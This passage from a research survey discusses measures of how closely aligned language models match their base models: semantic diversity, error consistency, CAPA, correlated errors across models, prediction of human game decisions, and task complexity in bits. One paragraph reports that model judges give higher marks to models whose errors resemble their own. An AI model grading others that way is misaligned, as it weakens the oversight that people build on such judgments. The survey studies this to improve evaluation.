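Karouzos and colleagues compared a base model with later versions, using the same sampling settings for each. They measured the variety in meaning among 16 responses to each prompt, averaged over 15 tasks. In the version of OLMo 3 trained to reason step by step, instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the later stages changed little. In the ordinary assistant version, instruction tuning removed 38% and preference alignment another 23%. Both versions ended with roughly a third of the base model's variety. Models trained on rewards directly from the base model kept 93%.

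Fortier and colleagues found that self-similarity was already high after instruction tuning and rose only modestly later, even in the ordinary assistant version of OLMo 3. Their results may differ from those of Karouzos and colleagues because they used open-ended questions, while Karouzos and colleagues found the largest effect of preference alignment in summarization and in reasoning about code. Fortier and colleagues also found that the prompts that drew the most repetitive responses after one training stage nearly always did so after the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

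In Karouzos and colleagues' study, responses lost variety in meaning but not in wording. The reasoning version's stories were much closer to each other in embeddings than the base model's, but a measure of how many different word sequences they used rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If a model like this were the teacher, the similarity among its own responses would set a high standard in embeddings and probably a much easier one in shared words, which is the kind of similarity Lake and colleagues measured.

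## Comparing answers, errors and performance on tasks

A similarity score averages over a whole response, so it gives little weight to the one word that may matter most. On the pastry problem, a retrained Llama 2 model wrote 894 dollars instead of 694. If that solution and a correct one each had 60 distinct stems and differed only in the total, they would share 59 of 61 stems, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.97. Two replies to a dangerous request can likewise give the same warnings for 200 words before one refuses and the other gives the instructions. Responses can also give the same answer with no words in common, as "Twelve" and "There are a dozen eggs in the box" do.

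Researchers can compare two models' behavior more directly by looking at which questions they get wrong, which choices they make in a game, or how much help a base model needs to reach a given score.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two models that each answer half the questions on a test correctly may get opposite halves right, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that they respond similarly. Counting how often they agree isn't enough either, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They used it to compare image-recognition networks with people, but it works for any two systems that answer the same questions.

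If two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

It is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts.

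If two models each get 90 of 100 questions right, we would expect them to agree by chance (both right or both wrong) on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the questions. If they agree on 0.90, the error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. At that level of agreement, both models fail on the same five questions, compared with one expected by chance.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two models are equally accurate, this number is the share of results that one model would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time. The models in the example behave as if one copied 44% of its successes and failures from the other.

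This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ, as they usually do for a base model and its aligned version. Error consistency then can't reach 1, because one model must succeed on some questions where the other fails. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the Llama 2 7B base model solved 3.7% and Llama 2 Chat solved 23.0%. Their error consistency could be at most 0.23, even if the chat model solved every problem that the base model did. A low score might therefore reflect only the gap in ability. Prompting the base model until it is about as accurate as the aligned one, and then comparing their errors, would be more informative.

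The measure is also noisy. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval for a true value of 0.5 was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

Geirhos and colleagues add that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar method. For example, the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always give the same output but work differently. This limitation matters less for a claim about behavior, which concerns only the model's output.

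### Which wrong answer, and with what probability

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. For example, it counts two models as agreeing on the capital of Australia if one answers Sydney and the other answers Melbourne. It also uses only each model's final choice and ignores the model's confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

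CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option in a multiple-choice question. The observed agreement is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Averaged over a test $D$, this is

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x),$$

where $o$ runs over the options for question $x$. For the chance level, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA assumes that unrelated models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. With $n$ options per question, the chance level is

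$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

The two quantities then go into the same formula as before.

In the example with two 90% accurate models, suppose that every question has four options and that each model gives its chosen option a probability of 1. CAPA is 0.46 if the models give the same wrong answer to each of the five questions that both miss, and 0.20 if their wrong answers differ on all five. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

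Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can be well below 1 even when two models always prefer the same option. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions that have two options each. Model A gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and model B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is the first option for the first question and the second option for the second. Both models prefer the first option both times, so their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.21. The last two rows below extend the example by comparing each model with an exact copy of itself.

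| Pair | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.61 | 0.505 | 0.21 |
| A and a copy of A | 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.49 |
| B and a copy of B | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.09 |

Model B has a lower CAPA score with its own copy than with model A, because B is unsure of its answers and A is more confident. CAPA therefore needs a reference level, just as word overlap does. Goel and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on these tests, meaning that their probabilities matched how often they were right, while instruction-tuned models were overconfident. This makes base and aligned models harder to compare, because CAPA could rise after alignment simply because the models became more certain.

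### Errors become more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models by accuracy into five groups, then averaged each model's CAPA scores with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had clearly higher scores, including in each of the 14 subjects. The trend also appeared with error consistency and with a version of CAPA that uses only each model's top answer, so greater confidence among more accurate models can't be the whole explanation.

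The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. In a small comparison of models with similar accuracy, the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had a CAPA of 0.04, while their instruction-tuned versions had 0.17. For Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B, CAPA rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Instruction tuning may make models from different developers fail in similar ways, perhaps because the developers use similar training examples. But CAPA uses the models' probabilities, so overconfidence could account for some of the increase. Goel and colleagues compared base models only with other base models, and instruction-tuned models only with each other. They did not test whether a base model makes the same mistakes as its own aligned version, which the claim about imitation would require.

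*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the percentage of the time that two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer, size and architecture where they had the data. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

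Shared errors are still common in 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. On one test, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

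But models can share many errors without having much else in common, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer, which people might choose too. CAPA's chance level assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, so it is probably too low, just as unrelated prompts gave too low a baseline in the Artificial Hivemind survey. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has a stricter baseline. For each question, it uses the responses of all the other models to estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer.

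The format of a test can also create agreement. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When the options changed places, the pattern followed the letter, not the content. Although the pattern came mainly from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, it is a good reason to shuffle the options when comparing a weak base model with its aligned version.

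Shared errors also make one model an unreliable judge of another. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' written answers without showing it the correct ones. It accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's got higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate both quality and similarity in their imitation study, so some of their ratings may reflect mistakes that GPT-4 shares with the models.

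Comparing answers works better than measuring word overlap when the responses are in different languages. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used CAPA to compare eight Gemma and Qwen models on the same multiple-choice questions in 20 languages. Larger models answered more consistently across languages. A model also generally agreed more with its own answers in another language than with other models' answers in the same language. Counting shared words in written answers would probably reverse this second finding, since a Spanish answer and a Korean one share almost no words.

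### Predicting people's decisions in games

Tests with correct answers don't cover matters of choice, such as whether to accept an unfair offer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Depending on the game, players bargained over a sum of money, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims about a product, or repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner.

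For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game, followed by the start of a data record that the model had to complete with a word such as "accept" or "reject". They read the next-token probabilities of these words directly, so the results involved no random sampling. They correlated each model's probabilities with people's choices and recorded which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They left out pairs where neither model predicted people well or where one model gave the decision words too little probability.

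| Decisions | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the aligned model did better |
|---|---|---|
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt's format did not explain the base models' advantage in multi-round games. The base models still won by about five to one when both models received plain text and when both received the aligned model's chat format. In two of the game types, the researchers tried ten versions of the prompt, including some that described the player as selfish or fair-minded and one with an instruction to predict what a person would do. The base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

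Shapira and colleagues argue that the results arise because alignment shifts a model toward how people are supposed to act. In single-round games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing course alone. Aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with this equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. In longer games, people bluff, retaliate and respond to how others have treated them, and the base models predicted this behavior better. The reversal between single-round and longer games is good evidence against the idea that alignment simply damages a model's ability to predict people, because aligned models would then predict worse in both. It is weaker evidence for the explanation based on norms, because single-round games are also standard textbook material and alignment may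 reinforce textbook answers.

The study shows that base and aligned models behave differently, which word overlap could hardly detect because each decision is a single word. A best-of-five comparison wouldn't help either, because five draws from two options will often include both. But the study doesn't show how large the difference is, because it compares each model with people rather than with the other model. If a base model's predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with people's choices and an aligned model's had 0.1, the two models' predictions could still have a correlation of up to 0.91 with each other. The researchers could measure the correlation between the models directly from the probabilities they already have.

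The study also doesn't test how closely prompting could bring a base model's choices to those of its aligned version. None of the prompts showed a base model examples of its aligned version's decisions, as Lake and colleagues' prompts did with written answers. The results show that base and aligned models make different choices under ordinary prompts, and that changing the format or persona isn't enough to remove the difference.

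### How much information a base model needs

A base model that does worse than an aligned one may only need a better prompt, or it may need a lot of new information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who restated the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of short programs, measure that information in bits. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of reaching an average score of $\delta$ with the help of a model $\theta$ is

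$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches this score when it can use the model.

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. Standard software libraries don't count toward its length. The researchers use the model itself to compress prompts and training examples. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so all their figures are upper limits.

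Researchers tested three models on grade-school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following formatting instructions. A program of 3,992 bits, or about 500 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

The last part of the improvement took far more bits. The pretrained Olmo3-7B's best score in mathematics, 67.6%, took about 5 million bits (roughly 600 kilobytes), and the best score on format instructions, 68.5%, took 25 million. An untrained network with the same design never got above 1.1% in mathematics, however long the program, so nearly all of the ability depended on pretraining. The drop to about a kilobyte after further training may partly be because that training included practice material for both tests.

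This definition helps separate what a base model contributes to an imitation from what a content hint contributes. A program must be complete before the question arrives, so it can't include a summary of the teacher's answer to that question. It can include three example questions with the teacher's answers, because these stay the same for every new question. To write the summaries, the program would need to contain the teacher, and a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision. Storing only the difference between the teacher and the base model, at one bit per parameter, would still take almost a gigabyte.

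Lake and colleagues' results with hints are therefore not evidence that a short program can turn the base model into its teacher. Their results without hints are evidence that a short program can make the base model resemble its teacher, but less closely. For Llama 2, the similarity was at most about three quarters of the teacher's self-similarity.

Next-token probabilities could also show how much a hint contributes to a single answer. Suppose that storing one of the teacher's answers takes 6,000 bits with an ordinary compression program, 1,000 bits with the base model and its example answers, and 800 bits when the base model also has the hint. The base model and examples save 5,000 bits, and the hint saves another 200. With real figures, the base model would probably also save far more than the hint, because most of the information in a text is spelling, grammar and common phrases.

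Any competent language model would supply most of that, so a fairer comparison would use an unrelated base model as a control, which the imitation experiment lacked. A count of bits also does not measure how much each bit matters. Choosing between "yes" and "no" takes only one bit if both are equally likely, but it can reverse the meaning of the whole answer.

Task complexity also doesn't measure whether two models succeed and fail on the same problems, but error consistency could. If each model solves 72% of a set of problems, the problems that both solve could make up as little as 44% of the set. So even if a short prompt brings a base model up to an aligned model's score, the two may solve partly different problems.

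### Open-ended answers and rare behavior

Most of what people ask an assistant to write has no answer key. Goel and colleagues kept to multiple-choice questions because methods for evaluating free text are still developing. Their measure also uses the probabilities of the listed options, not a written response. A base model could give the correct option the highest probability but respond with a list of further questions when a user asks the same question without options.

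Researchers can measure agreement on some open-ended answers by first reducing each one to a verdict. Lake and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort responses to controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and other. The next step would be to calculate agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, the older statistic on which error consistency is based. Kappa can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how often each model gives each verdict.

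Suppose two models each answer "both" to 80% of the questions, "yes" to 10% and "no" to 10%. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 of the questions. If they actually agree on 0.70 of them, kappa is only 0.12, so nearly all of their agreement comes from a shared habit of presenting both sides. The aligned model's agreement with itself across repeated samples would again be the natural upper reference. This method would detect when two responses use the same words but reach opposite conclusions, but it would miss differences in their reasons.

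Every average can hide rare behavior. If a prompted base model matches its teacher perfectly except that it gives dangerous instructions in one response out of 1,000, a test of 400 responses has a 67% chance of containing no such case. A single case would change the rate of agreement by only 0.0025, which is much smaller than the sampling error in error consistency.

When a behavior never appears in $n$ independent responses, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. Lake and colleagues drew five responses to each of 434 controversial questions, or 2,170 per model. Even if these were all independent, finding no dangerous response among them could only rule out rates above about 1 in 700 for questions of that kind. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 responses. It is usually more practical to choose prompts that are likely to provoke the behavior, such as harmful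 requests, and compare how often each model refuses.
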